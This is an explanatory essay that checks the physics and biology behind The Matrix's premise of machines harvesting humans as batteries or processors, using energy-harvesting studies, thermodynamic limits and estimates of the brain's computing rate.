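# Why human bodies would make poor batteries or processors for a machine intelligence

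## The idea of harvesting humans, and how to test it

In some science fiction, an artificial intelligence defeats humanity and then keeps people alive to harvest energy from their bodies or computation from their brains. The best-known example is Lana and Lilly Wachowski's 1999 film *The Matrix*. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* describes a global machine intelligence, some two centuries from now, that farms humans "as living batteries" while their minds inhabit a simulation of 1999. The same entry credits the film with bringing major themes of written science fiction to a much wider public, and captivity in pods is now a stock image of what a hostile AI might do to people.

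Whether harvesting humans makes sense is largely a question of physics, engineering and cost. We can compare the energy a body takes in with the energy it gives out, and the computing a brain does with the power it uses. Viewers began raising objections on these grounds within ten days of the film's American release, and most have held up well.

### What the film claims

Morpheus, who captains a crew of human rebels, explains the arrangement to Neo, a hacker whom the crew has just woken from the simulation. He says that early in the twenty-first century, humanity created an AI that gave rise to a race of machines, and the two sides went to war. The machines ran on solar power, so the humans blackened the sky, and the machines turned to human bodies instead. In a fan transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus credits each person with "more bio-electricity than a 120-volt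 battery" and more than 25,000 BTUs (British thermal units, an older unit of energy) of heat. He adds that the machines combine this with "a form of fusion", the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun, and so have all the energy they could ever need. He does not explain what human bodies contribute beyond what fusion already provides.

The machines run the rest of the arrangement like a farm, growing people in vast fields of pods and feeding the liquefied dead to the living through tubes. In a 1999 online chat with fans, which the blog post *Q&A RELOADED* (2003) excerpts, the Wachowskis confirmed that last detail and called it a statement on recycling. The simulation keeps the captives quiet. Agent Smith, a program that polices it, tells Morpheus that the machines first built a world without suffering, but human minds refused to accept it and "entire crops were lost".

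We can't tell from Morpheus's two numbers how much power a person supplies. Volts measure the electrical push behind a current, and a 120-volt battery can deliver a lot of power or very little. BTUs do measure energy, but Morpheus doesn't say whether a person produces 25,000 of them in an hour, a day or a month. The next section adds a time period so that we can check the figure.

### Brains instead of bodies

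In another version of the story, the machines keep people to use their brains as processors in an enormous computer. This claim needs a different refutation. A power supply has to deliver more usable energy than its owner puts in, which puts a creature that must eat at a disadvantage. But every computer consumes energy, so a brain would be worth using if it did some useful computation more efficiently than the hardware the machines could build.

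The processor version also explains why the pods hold people instead of other animals, since the machines would need human minds. If they needed only heat, cows would work too. *Animals in The Matrix* points out that any large mammal gives off at least as much heat as a human. Yet the film's makers said that the animals in the simulation were only computer images, so there are no cows in the pods.

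This version does have a documented origin in 1999. In *Fragile Things*, the novelist Neil Gaiman (2018) recalls that his agent asked him for a story for the website of an unreleased film, and that the filmmakers' side sent a script. He read it and wrote "Goliath", which went online about a week before the film opened. The Independent's review of the collection, *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman*, describes the story as a commission for the film's online publicity campaign, which makes it an official tie-in but not part of the film.

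*Matrix Comics*, a detailed summary on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, describes how the human computer works. The narrator, a young man in London, sees his world melt away, and a stranger explains that a missile has just killed two hundred thousand people whom the machines had wired together in parallel as a central processing unit. A backup group takes over. Aliens are attacking the Earth, and the machines run the whole system at high speed while they work out a response, so ten years of the narrator's life pass in 37 minutes. He later tries to tell his girlfriend that people are really "central processing units or just cheap memory chips", and that they dream their lives on the small fraction of their brains that the machines leave free.

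Fans sometimes credit a novelization of the film with the same idea, but that attribution is shaky, and "Goliath" is the only reliable source. The claim, as it circulates, includes no author, publisher or date for the book. SF Encyclopedia's account of the franchise covers the sequels, the animated shorts, the video game and the collected webcomics, but mentions no novelization.

Many fans believe that the Wachowskis originally had the machines computing with human brains, and that studio executives, worried that audiences would not understand, made them switch to batteries. *Lana Wachowski is doing a new Matrix movie*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, repeats this as fact. David Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, treats it as a persistent rumour. *Animals in The Matrix* describes a search that found no support for the story, but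 still considers it plausible.

There is no good evidence for this claim. None of these writers cites an early draft of the script or a named executive, either of which would largely settle the matter. The remaining evidence is circumstantial. In *Flashback The Matrix*, an article from the American Society of Cinematographers, Lana Wachowski recalls that hardly anyone in Hollywood understood the script and that people found it too complicated and dense. The article connects these complaints with the film's whole narrative and its visual ambitions, not with the machines' reasons for keeping people. In the 1999 chat, the Wachowskis reported only a little rewriting, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the fan had asked about rewriting during filming, and a change of premise would have come earlier.

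Gaiman's story, in which people are processors, is weak evidence for the rumour of a suppressed draft. He worked from a script, and the rumour would look much stronger if that script lacked the battery speech, but he does not describe what it contained. He could also easily have thought of the idea himself, as other people have. In *Why do the machines need humans?*, the screenwriter John August (2009) proposed his own fix to the plot, in which people serve as "organic CPUs", and wrote new lines for Morpheus explaining that brains can imagine and create where silicon cannot.

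Who thought of the processor idea first doesn't affect whether it would work. It is stronger than the battery idea, and later sections examine it at greater length.

### Early objections

Some of the first technical complaints appeared on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In April 1999 the economist Robin Hanson posted a list of things in the film that he found absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) quotes the list in his reply of 9 April, *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*. Hanson could not believe that AIs running a planet would be unable to find a hidden human city on it. He also found it absurd that, after humans cloud the skies to deprive the AIs of sunlight, the AIs grow humans as an energy source and build a virtual reality to distract them. This second complaint expressed disbelief more than it argued, but it identified the weak point in the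 plot, since growing people is an odd way to replace lost sunlight.

The next day Scott Badger (1999), another member of the list, asked in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* why the machines wouldn't use other animals, or geothermal or nuclear power. He also asked why, even if human bodies had some special merit as an energy source, the machines would bother with an elaborate simulation.

Yudkowsky at first suggested, in his 1999 reply, that a sequel could explain away the plot holes by making the AIs insane. By November 2000 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When another member asked whether the AI could have found a better energy source than humans, he emphatically answered yes. In *Re: Matrix*, Yudkowsky (2000) called the concept silly because all human body heat is recycled solar energy.

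The main physical objection is that human bodies only release energy that first came from the sun. Plants capture sunlight and store some of it as chemical energy. People eat the plants, or animals that ate them, and their bodies turn the stored energy into heat and a little movement. Without sunlight, the plants have no energy to store. Feeding the dead to the living doesn't solve this, because a corpse holds only a small part of the energy the person ate over a lifetime, and the rest has already left as heat. The machines could light greenhouses with their fusion reactors, but then fusion would be supplying the energy, and the humans would be an unnecessary step that turns it mostly into body heat.

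Yudkowsky had tried to excuse the film's premise by suggesting that the pods might have contained a separate, incomprehensible power source that worked only to support the human inside. He conceded that the film's line about fusion ruled out even this explanation, though Morpheus might be wrong about physics because he had learned it inside the Matrix. He suggested that a sequel drop the batteries and make the Matrix the result of a deranged interpretation of some law about preserving human civilization, similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots.

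Wheeler later proposed a similar defense of the premise. In the third film, the machines delete any program that has no purpose. Wheeler proposes that they applied the same law to their human prisoners, and that some machines would have fought a civil war rather than permit a genocide. Making every human a power source, however weak, gave every human a purpose and prevented the war. The proposal is ingenious, but it fully concedes the energy argument. On Wheeler's account, the power supply is a legal fiction, and the machines could almost certainly run their society on fusion alone.

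### The quantities involved

A joule (J) is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt (W) is a rate of one joule per second, so a 10 W light bulb uses 10 joules every second it is on. One BTU is about 1,055 joules, and one food calorie (a kilocalorie) is about 4,184. It is easy to confuse an amount of energy with a rate, and the difference matters a good deal when comparing a body with a power station. Wheeler notes the difference between BTUs and BTUs per hour but reasonably treats it as unimportant in his essay about machine law.

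An energy source supplies new energy to a system, as sunlight does for the Earth and fusion fuel would for the machines. A store, such as a battery, gives back energy put in earlier. A converter changes energy from one form to another and loses some of it on the way, as a car engine does with petrol. The film calls people batteries but treats them as a source, and Wheeler remarks that the characters seem to mean generators. A living body is mainly a converter. It takes in chemical energy as food and gives out nearly all of it as heat, keeping a modest store of fat and sugar for use between meals.

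A person's heat output can be estimated from the food they eat. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and keeps a steady weight takes in about 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 W over the 86,400 seconds in a day. Wheeler cites 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs of heat a day for one body, or 73 to 122 W. Physiologists estimate the resting rate from oxygen use, because the body releases about 20 joules of food energy for each millilitre of oxygen it uses. A typical adult at rest uses around 250 millilitres a minute, which corresponds to 83 W. Resting adults therefore produce roughly 80 to 100 W, and 100 W is a convenient round figure.

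The same method gives the brain's share. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses close to 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute, which comes to about 17 W. Writers usually round this to 20 W, which is a fifth of the body's total, though the brain is only a fiftieth of the body's weight. The brain can't work without the heart, lungs, liver and other organs, so keeping one running takes closer to 100 W, not counting any power used outside the body.

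The basic unit for computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Computers use the floating-point format to handle very large and very small values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and dividing it by watts gives operations per joule. For example, a chip that performs a trillion operations per second on 100 W performs ten billion per joule. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so anyone comparing them with chips has to decide what counts as an operation in a brain, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

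### The test

To justify the pods, a human body must give the machines more than they could get by using the same resources another way. Bodies give off heat, and Wheeler mentions a device from the University of Colorado Boulder that turns body heat into enough electricity for a watch. Brains also compute. But getting that output would take food, the material in the pods and the bodies, and the work of growing people for years and running a simulated world to keep them calm. The machines could instead burn the food, build something else from the material, and put the work into reactors or chips.

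This kind of comparison applies only to machines that keep people for what they produce. It cannot rule out a machine that keeps them because a law requires it, as in Wheeler's story, or because of a garbled instruction to preserve them, as in Yudkowsky's. Where the motive is power or processing, the test for each version of the idea is whether the same food, matter and effort could do the job better some other way. Badger was already asking a slightly narrower form of this question in April 1999.

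## The human body as a power supply

Engineers have drawn electricity from people's skin, knees and blood sugar, so the machines in the film could certainly get some power from a human body. The amount depends on how the body uses the energy in its food.

### From food to heat

Digestion breaks food into small molecules, mainly glucose, fatty acids and amino acids, and the blood carries these to the cells. The cells combine them with oxygen and use part of the energy released to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule that delivers energy in small portions. Cells split ATP to contract muscles, pump charged atoms across membranes and build proteins. A little of the food's energy leaves in urine and faeces, but calorie counts on food labels already allow for this.

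Each step gives off heat. *An Equivocal Final Link*, which models heart muscle with data mostly from rats and mice, estimates that 80% of the fuel's available energy reaches ATP and that the muscle turns 20% of that into mechanical work, for an overall efficiency of 16%. *Assessment of entropy accumulation in human subjects* uses much lower figures for the first step, at 34.6% for glucose, 32.2% for a common fatty acid and 10.4% for an average amino acid. Much of the gap probably comes from how much energy each paper counts per ATP molecule. The 34.6% figure for glucose implies about 30 kilojoules per mole of ATP, the textbook value under standard conditions, but ATP in a living cell releases nearly twice as much.

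The disagreement hardly matters for a power supply, because nearly all the energy ends up as heat whichever figure is right. Energy that never reaches ATP becomes heat at once. The rest becomes heat later, as friction in the blood vessels uses up the heart's work, charged atoms leak back across cell membranes, and cells break down the proteins they have built. The "bioelectricity" that Morpheus mentions comes from those same charged atoms, so its energy is already counted in the energy from food.

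*Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans*, a 2023 study of people cycling inside a sealed chamber that measures their heat, writes the balance as an equation:

chemical energy released = heat produced + external work

External work means work done on something outside the body, such as a pedal. For someone lying still it is zero, and everything on the left side of the equation comes out as heat. A person who takes in more energy than they use stores the surplus, mostly as fat, and a person who takes in less draws on the store. Under this equation, a body cannot produce energy that it did not first take in. Experimenters confirmed this in the late nineteenth century with the Atwater-Rosa calorimeter, an early chamber of the same kind. *Indirect Calorimetry* reports that the energy in the fuel their subjects consumed matched the heat the subjects produced.

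### Checking the film's numbers

Morpheus's 25,000 BTUs come to 26.4 megajoules (MJ). A body that released this much energy in an hour would produce 7,300 W. A sprinter uses about 1,630 W, according to Starner's (1996) study of human-powered wearable computers. Released over a month, the 26.4 MJ would average only 10 W, far too little to keep anyone alive.

Morpheus's figure of 25,000 BTUs is most naturally read as a daily total, which works out to 305 W, about three times the heat given off by a person resting in a pod. *Biomechanical energy harvesting from human motion* (Riemer and Shapiro, 2011) lists the same wattage, by coincidence, for a person walking at three miles an hour. To match Morpheus's figure, each captive would have to walk around the clock and eat some 6,300 kilocalories a day.

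The comparison with a 120-volt battery isn't enough to calculate the body's power output, because power is voltage multiplied by current and Morpheus doesn't state the current. Batteries of the same voltage can also store very different amounts of energy. Eighty 1.5-volt AA cells joined end to end make a 120-volt battery that holds about 0.8 MJ, at roughly 10,000 joules per cell. Eighty watch batteries joined the same way give about the same voltage but hold a small fraction of the energy.

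A device can produce a high voltage but very little power. *Self-powered intelligence for personalized healthcare* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists a motion harvester that separates electric charge by rubbing two materials together, like a balloon on a jumper. It reaches 166 volts, more than Morpheus's battery, but its power peaks at 190 microwatts (millionths of a watt). Lighting a 10 W bulb would take more than 50,000 of these harvesters, all at peak power.

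### How much of the heat an engine could use

A body's heat is hard to use because the body is barely warmer than its surroundings. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the remainder to something cold. The second law of thermodynamics requires it to release at least T_cold/T_hot joules for each joule it takes in, where both temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. The largest share it can turn into work is therefore

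1 − T_cold/T_hot

which is the Carnot limit. For a body at 310 K (37 °C) in a room at 293 K (20 °C), this is 1 − 293/310, or 5.5%. In a warmer room, at 27 °C, Starner gets 3.2%. A seated person gives off 116 W in Starner's table, so a perfect engine would collect between 3.7 and 6.4 W.

Even that range assumes the engine can capture all the body's heat. Some of the heat leaves in water vapour from the skin and lungs, and an engine that relies on warm skin can't use it. Starner puts this share at 25% for a person who isn't sweating, which lowers the range to 2.8–4.8 W. Riemer and Shapiro's table gives 40% for someone seated at rest. A body submerged in fluid, as in the film's pods, would lose much less heat this way, so the machines may be able to ignore this loss.

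The body's defences against cold make its heat hard to harvest. When an engine draws heat from a patch of skin, the blood vessels there narrow, the patch cools, and the temperature difference that drives the engine shrinks. Starner concludes that the engine would have to enclose the wearer in something like a wet suit. A more practical neck collar would yield at most about a third of a watt.

Blocking the sun would cool the planet and raise the Carnot limit, to 12% at an outside temperature of 0 °C and 25% at −40 °C. At −40 °C, a perfect engine could draw 25 W from a body producing 100 W, provided that the pod let heat escape only through the engine and no faster than the body made it. If heat escaped faster, the person would freeze or need more food. The limit reaches 100% only when the cold side is at absolute zero, and even then the machines would recover only the energy in the food.

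Actual devices fall well short of the limit. Most body-heat harvesters are thermoelectric, meaning that they contain materials which produce a voltage when one side is warmer than the other. Their efficiency is the Carnot limit multiplied by a second fraction:

(√(1 + ZT) − 1) / (√(1 + ZT) + T_cold/T_hot)

Here ZT is a score for the material, and it is higher for materials that conduct electricity well and heat badly. Riemer and Shapiro took ZT = 1 as the typical upper limit for generators and calculated an efficiency of 2.15% for a body in air at 0 °C. In a 20 °C room, the same formula gives about 1%. Raising ZT to 3 would increase the efficiency at 0 °C to only about 4%. ZT has improved slowly. Fifteen years later, Cai and colleagues cited a flexible film with a ZT of 1.06 as a recent advance.

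### Three uses for a day's food

An ordinary adult diet supplies about 10 MJ (2,400 kilocalories) a day. If the machines fed this to someone lying still in a 20 °C room and ran a perfect heat engine on the body heat, they would get at most 0.55 MJ of electricity a day, an average of about 6 W.

The machines could also put the person to work. Muscles convert chemical energy directly to motion, so the Carnot limit for body heat doesn't apply to them, and they do better than a heat engine at body temperature. Matomäki, Linnamo and Kyröläinen (2019), in *A Comparison of Methodological Approaches to Measuring Cycling Mechanical Efficiency*, measured fourteen active people on exercise bikes. At 150 W of pedalling power, the cyclists turned 20.0% of the energy they used into work. Counting only the extra energy needed for each increase in effort, they turned 23.8% into work. *Exergy Analysis of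 the Musculoskeletal System Efficiency during Aerobic and Anaerobic Activities* reports around 30% for cycling, but from only two subjects and with a slightly different measure. For the extra effort, 25% is a fair round figure, though perhaps a little generous.

Wheeler applies the 25% efficiency to all the food that the machines supply, which overstates the output. A person first uses energy to stay alive, and only the remainder is available for pedalling. If F is the day's food energy and R is the resting requirement, the work is 0.25 × (F − R). Someone who rests at 83 W needs 7.2 MJ a day, which leaves 2.8 MJ of a 10 MJ diet for pedalling and yields 0.7 MJ of work.

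More food improves the ratio, because the resting requirement becomes a smaller part of the total. The people in the film's pods don't pedal, but someone who pedalled at 150 W for four hours and rested for the other twenty would need nearly 17 MJ and deliver about 2.2 MJ, or 13%. No amount of extra food would raise the share to 25%.

Ward suggests in *Science Behind the Fiction* that the machines let humanity die off and instead burn the liquefied food meant for the feeding tubes. An ordinary steam power plant turns roughly 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so 10 MJ of dry food would give about 3.5 MJ of electricity. Wet food would give less, but the machines could leave out the water.

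| Use of 10 MJ of food | Work or electricity obtained | Average over a day |
|---|---|---|
| Feed a resting person and run a perfect heat engine at 20 °C | 0.55 MJ at most | 6 W |
| Feed a person who pedals with all the energy not needed at rest | about 0.7 MJ | 8 W |
| Burn it in an ordinary power plant | about 3.5 MJ | 41 W |

Combining the first two methods, with a captive pedalling inside a perfect heat engine, would supply about 1.2 MJ, a third of what the power plant delivers. The perfect engine would match the ordinary plant only if the outside temperature fell to about −72 °C, and that cold would make the plant more efficient too. These figures leave out the energy spent on the pods, the pumps and the simulation, so they overstate the body's net output.

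### What experimenters have measured

People build body-powered devices to run a watch, a medical sensor or a pacemaker without changing its battery, and a tiny output is enough for that. Cai and colleagues put the output of typical wearable and implanted harvesters of heat and motion between microwatts and milliwatts (thousandths of a watt).

The best heat harvesters would supply somewhat more power than this suggests if they covered the whole body. *High‐Performance Stretchable Thermoelectric Generator for Self‐Powered Wearable Electronics* describes a device worn on the forehead in air at about 15 °C. It produced 13.8 microwatts per square centimetre in still air and 71.8 in a breeze of two metres per second. At those rates, covering an adult's roughly 1.8 square metres of skin would supply 0.25 W in still air and 1.3 W in the breeze. *Advancing Wearable Technologies with Hydrogels*, a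 December 2025 review, credits another team with 44 microwatts per square centimetre in still air and 156.5 with airflow, or 0.8 W and 2.8 W over the whole body. These totals are optimistic because the forehead is warm and usually bare, and any fans needed to blow air over the pods would use some of the power.

Complete devices give a better idea of how much power a wearer gets. *Principle and Applications of Thermoelectric Generators* (2025) describes a flexible generator with a copper-foam heat sink that supplied 2.8 milliwatts from the forehead of a person walking at night and 8.5 milliwatts during cycling.

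Motion can supply more power, some of it with very little extra effort from the wearer. In each stride, the leg muscles act as brakes for part of the time, and a generator can take over some of that braking, as in a hybrid car. Riemer and Shapiro describe a knee brace that does this. A pair of these braces produced 5 W during brisk walking for an extra 4.8 W of food energy, not counting the effort of carrying 1.6 kilograms on each leg. The output could exceed the extra input because the braces recovered energy that the walker's muscles had already supplied, and walking uses some 300 W. A hand crank recovers no such energy, and takes about 4 joules of food energy for each joule generated.

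Other walking devices fall in the same range. A backpack with a 38-kilogram load on springs generated up to 7.4 W as the load bounced, and raised the wearer's energy use by 19 W. *A Wearable Lower Limb Exoskeleton*, a 2022 review, reports a maximum of 6.47 W from a 1.7-kilogram leg device at a walking speed of 5.1 kilometres an hour.

Theoretical estimates can be much higher. Starner calculated that 67 W is available from the fall of the heel, assuming that a 68-kilogram person takes two steps a second and drops five centimetres at each step. Riemer and Shapiro estimated about 2 W, assuming that the sole of a shoe compresses by only four millimetres and returns at least half of the energy by springing back. Their figure is more realistic, since walking would feel like crossing soft sand if the heel sank much further. A boot with a generator in its heel produced 0.8 W.

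None of this works for people who lie still, but their chests and hearts keep moving, and Starner considered drawing power from both. A turbine in a breathing mask might recover 0.4 W, and a tight band around the chest about the same. Blood flowing through the aorta carries 0.93 W, but a turbine there would make the heart work harder, which could be dangerous.

Glucose fuel cells are closer to what Morpheus seems to have in mind, because they take electricity straight from the body's chemistry. A catalyst at one electrode strips electrons from glucose. The electrons flow through a circuit to the other electrode, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. The Carnot limit doesn't apply because the cell isn't a heat engine. But *A Review on Catalytic Nanostructured Electrodes* (Niyazi, Leese and colleagues, 2026) explains that cells with metal or enzyme catalysts usually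 release only two of the 24 electrons that complete oxidation of a glucose molecule would give.

These fuel cells therefore produce little power. *Bioelectrochemical Systems* (2025) reports 38.7 microwatts from a fuel cell implanted in a rat's abdomen. In laboratory solutions at roughly the pH of blood, the best metal-catalyst cell that Niyazi and colleagues list produced 320 microwatts per square centimetre, and most others produced less than 100. Some enzyme cells reach higher power densities, but their enzymes break down, and even advanced versions can lose much of their output within 15 hours.

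According to the same review, fuel cells with metal catalysts reached up to 6,200 microwatts per square centimetre in strongly alkaline solutions with far more glucose than blood contains, almost twenty times the best result at the body's acidity. Machines with glucose to spare would therefore get more power from a fuel cell in a tank of alkaline solution than from one in a person. Inside a body, the fuel cell also competes with the organs for sugar. Mètode, a science magazine, notes that if machines drew off a person's energy through electrodes, too little would remain to keep the heart beating. The machines could add sugar, but it would have to keep the person alive as well as generate electricity.

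### Growing the food, and recycling the dead

The estimates so far leave out the energy needed to grow the food. Field crops commonly store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them over a year, and people can eat perhaps half of what the plants store. If a body turns that food into heat and a perfect heat engine converts the heat at 5.5% efficiency, about 0.03% of the original sunlight ends up as electricity. A solar panel with an efficiency of 20% would deliver some 700 times as much from the same field. Feeding people meat would lower the yield further, because an animal uses up most of the energy in its feed before anyone eats it. Mètode makes the same point about the food chain and recommends solar panels instead.

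Under a blackened sky, solar panels on the ground would be of little use, and crops would need lamps powered by fusion. If a generous 5% of the lamps' electricity ends up as edible food, 10 MJ of food takes 200 MJ of electricity, and the perfect heat engine returns 0.55 MJ of it. Perhaps machines this advanced could make fats and sugars in a factory with no losses, but they would still get back only 0.55 MJ for every 10 MJ they put in.

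In the film, the machines feed the living by liquefying the dead. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, estimated the calories in a human body to judge whether prehistoric cannibals were likely to have eaten people for nutrition. From chemical analyses of four men, Cole put the fat and protein in a whole adult male at about 144,000 kilocalories, or 600 MJ. The sample is small, and the total includes parts that few people would eat, but liquefying the whole body would make those parts usable.

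A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day could live on one corpse for 72 days. Over 70 years, that person eats about 51 million kilocalories, so a corpse supplies less than 0.3% of the food a person eats in a lifetime. Recycling corpses could therefore save the machines about one day's food a year for each captive.

If the dead were the only food, one person in 72 would have to die each day to feed the others, and the number of captives would halve about every 50 days. Starting from ten billion people and ignoring births, the last one would run out of food after about four and a half years. Cole cites Garn and Block, who had earlier doubted that cannibalism had much nutritional value unless a group could eat as many people in a year as it had members. By Cole's figures, eating that many would still meet only about a fifth of the group's needs.

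### The body as a store

The human body has one advantage over a battery as a store of energy, which is that fat holds about 38 MJ per kilogram, while a good lithium-ion cell holds about 1 MJ. Starner calculates that a 68-kilogram person with 15% body fat carries some 390 MJ in fat alone. Storing that much energy would take nearly 400 kilograms of lithium-ion cells.

Carrying energy as food can save a hiker weight. Riemer and Shapiro report that the spring-loaded backpack turned 19.5% of the extra food energy it required into electricity. They calculated that, on a long expedition, the extra food would weigh 19 times less than lithium batteries supplying the same electricity. Their figure for lithium, 0.41 MJ per kilogram, is now out of date, and they assumed that food has the energy density of pure fat, but the ratio would still be seven or eight with a modern cell. The hiker saves this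 weight by accepting an energy loss that would be absurd in a power station.

The machines would find a human body hard to charge and discharge. They would have to supply the energy as food, because an electric current can't recharge body fat. Most of that energy would leave the body as lukewarm heat, and even a perfect engine in a 20 °C room could convert only one-eighteenth of that heat into work. A lithium battery returns around 90% of the electricity put into it. The body also uses about 8 MJ a day at rest, even when the machines draw no power. That is 2% of Starner's 390 MJ, so without food the fat would be gone in about seven weeks.

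Burning every human body once would release about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, based on Cole's figure of 600 MJ per body and a population of about 8.3 billion. This estimate is too high, because children and most women weigh less than the men in Cole's sample, and boiling off the water in an adult body would use around 100 MJ. Even the full amount would meet the world's present energy use, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, for about three days. Sunlight delivers the same amount to the Earth in about half a minute.

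### Better sources of power

Dedoimedo (2026), a technology website, calculates that ten billion captives, each giving off a steady 100 W, would produce 1 terawatt (a trillion watts) of heat, and compares this with about 650 large nuclear reactors. That overstates the captives' usable output, because it compares their heat with the reactors' electricity. A perfect heat engine in a 20 °C room would turn the heat into 55 gigawatts (billion watts) of electricity, about as much as 35 reactors of the largest current type produce, and the captives would also need ten billion meals a day.

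Nuclear fuel is also compact. A person's food for a year contains about 3.7 billion joules. Splitting 46 milligrams of uranium-235 releases the same energy, and so does fusing about 11 milligrams of deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that most fusion designs use. A power plant would turn roughly a third of that heat into electricity because its steam is hundreds of degrees hotter than a human body.

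The humans blocked the machines' sunlight, but only below the clouds. Ward suggests building spires that rise above them. Panels in orbit would also be above the clouds and would receive about 1,360 W per square metre, compared with about 1,000 W on the ground in bright sun before the war. Cai and colleagues put the efficiency of most solar cells under study at 10–22%, and that of the best single-layer silicon cells above 27%. At 22%, a square metre of panel in full sun on the ground would produce 220 W of electricity, more than twice the total heat output of a resting person.

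Geothermal power would survive the war because the Earth's internal heat doesn't depend on sunlight. That heat is useful where drills can reach hot rock, although Dedoimedo's dismissal of it as not really useful is right for most places. Water at 200 °C has a Carnot limit of 38% when the outside is at 20 °C, seven times the limit for a human body, and real plants commonly achieve 10–20%. The Earth releases about 47 terawatts of heat through its surface, compared with 0.8 terawatts from everyone now alive. Most of the Earth's heat flow is too spread out to collect, but geothermal plants already run on the concentrated part.

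Low efficiency would matter little if producing body heat required no food. Dedoimedo gives the example of the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air in the tropics, which turns only 2.6% of its heat into motion and still generates 198 terawatts. No one has to supply that heat, so a wind turbine can be useful even though it collects only a little of the motion.

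## Brain operations per joule compared with computer chips

Many researchers think that brains do more useful computing per joule than today's chips. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper on the links between neuroscience and AI, calls today's AI inefficient because a brain carries out vastly more varied computation on roughly 20 W. One reason it gives is that a conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its processor, and moving data between the two takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself. In a brain, the same neurons and synapses store and process information.

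To compare brains with computer chips per joule, we need to know how many operations a brain performs, which is much harder to measure than its power use.

### Estimating the brain's computing rate

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a neuron fires, its spike travels down a branching fibre to thousands of synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There, the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the size of this effect, called the synapse's weight. Artificial neural networks, the basis of most current AI, use a simplified version of this scheme, in which a computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

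Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to work out how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match a brain at any mental task, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The main method is to count the signals that cross synapses and estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate each one:

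FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.

Many earlier writers assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith's rate is lower mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains can give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the many that rarely fire.

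The number of FLOPs per spike is more uncertain. If a spike's only relevant effect is to raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, one addition is enough to imitate it. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that reproducing this takes 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave some room for other effects that the single addition leaves out. The full range is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

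Carlsmith also considered three other methods:

- The functional method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.
- The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit, the least heat that physics allows a computer to give off when it erases one bit. This gives a ceiling of about 10²² bit erasures per second.
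- The communication method compares how fast information moves around a brain with how fast it moves around computers of known FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith gives less weight to the functional method, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He did not check the communication estimates. He concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range, that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance a computer would need more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on the question.

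These are estimates of how much computation would be enough for a computer to match a brain, which is not quite the same as what a brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying a steel bridge, which contains no bricks, to find out how many bricks it would take to build another bridge. The estimates may still be useful to someone building the computer.

With that reservation, we can divide Carlsmith's figures by the power a brain uses, first on its own and then with the body that keeps it alive.

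| Assumed computing rate | Operations per joule, brain alone (20 W) | Operations per joule, whole body (100 W) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Counting the whole body's energy use makes the brain five times less efficient, but the uncertainty about the brain's computing rate makes a far larger difference. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule for NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Depending on the row, a brain without the body is either about a third as efficient as an H100 or more than 3,000 times as efficient.

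### What counts as an operation

The estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ counts only synapses that are receiving a spike. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an update every millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update may take several FLOPs. For the same brain, this method can give an operation count up to 10,000 times as high.

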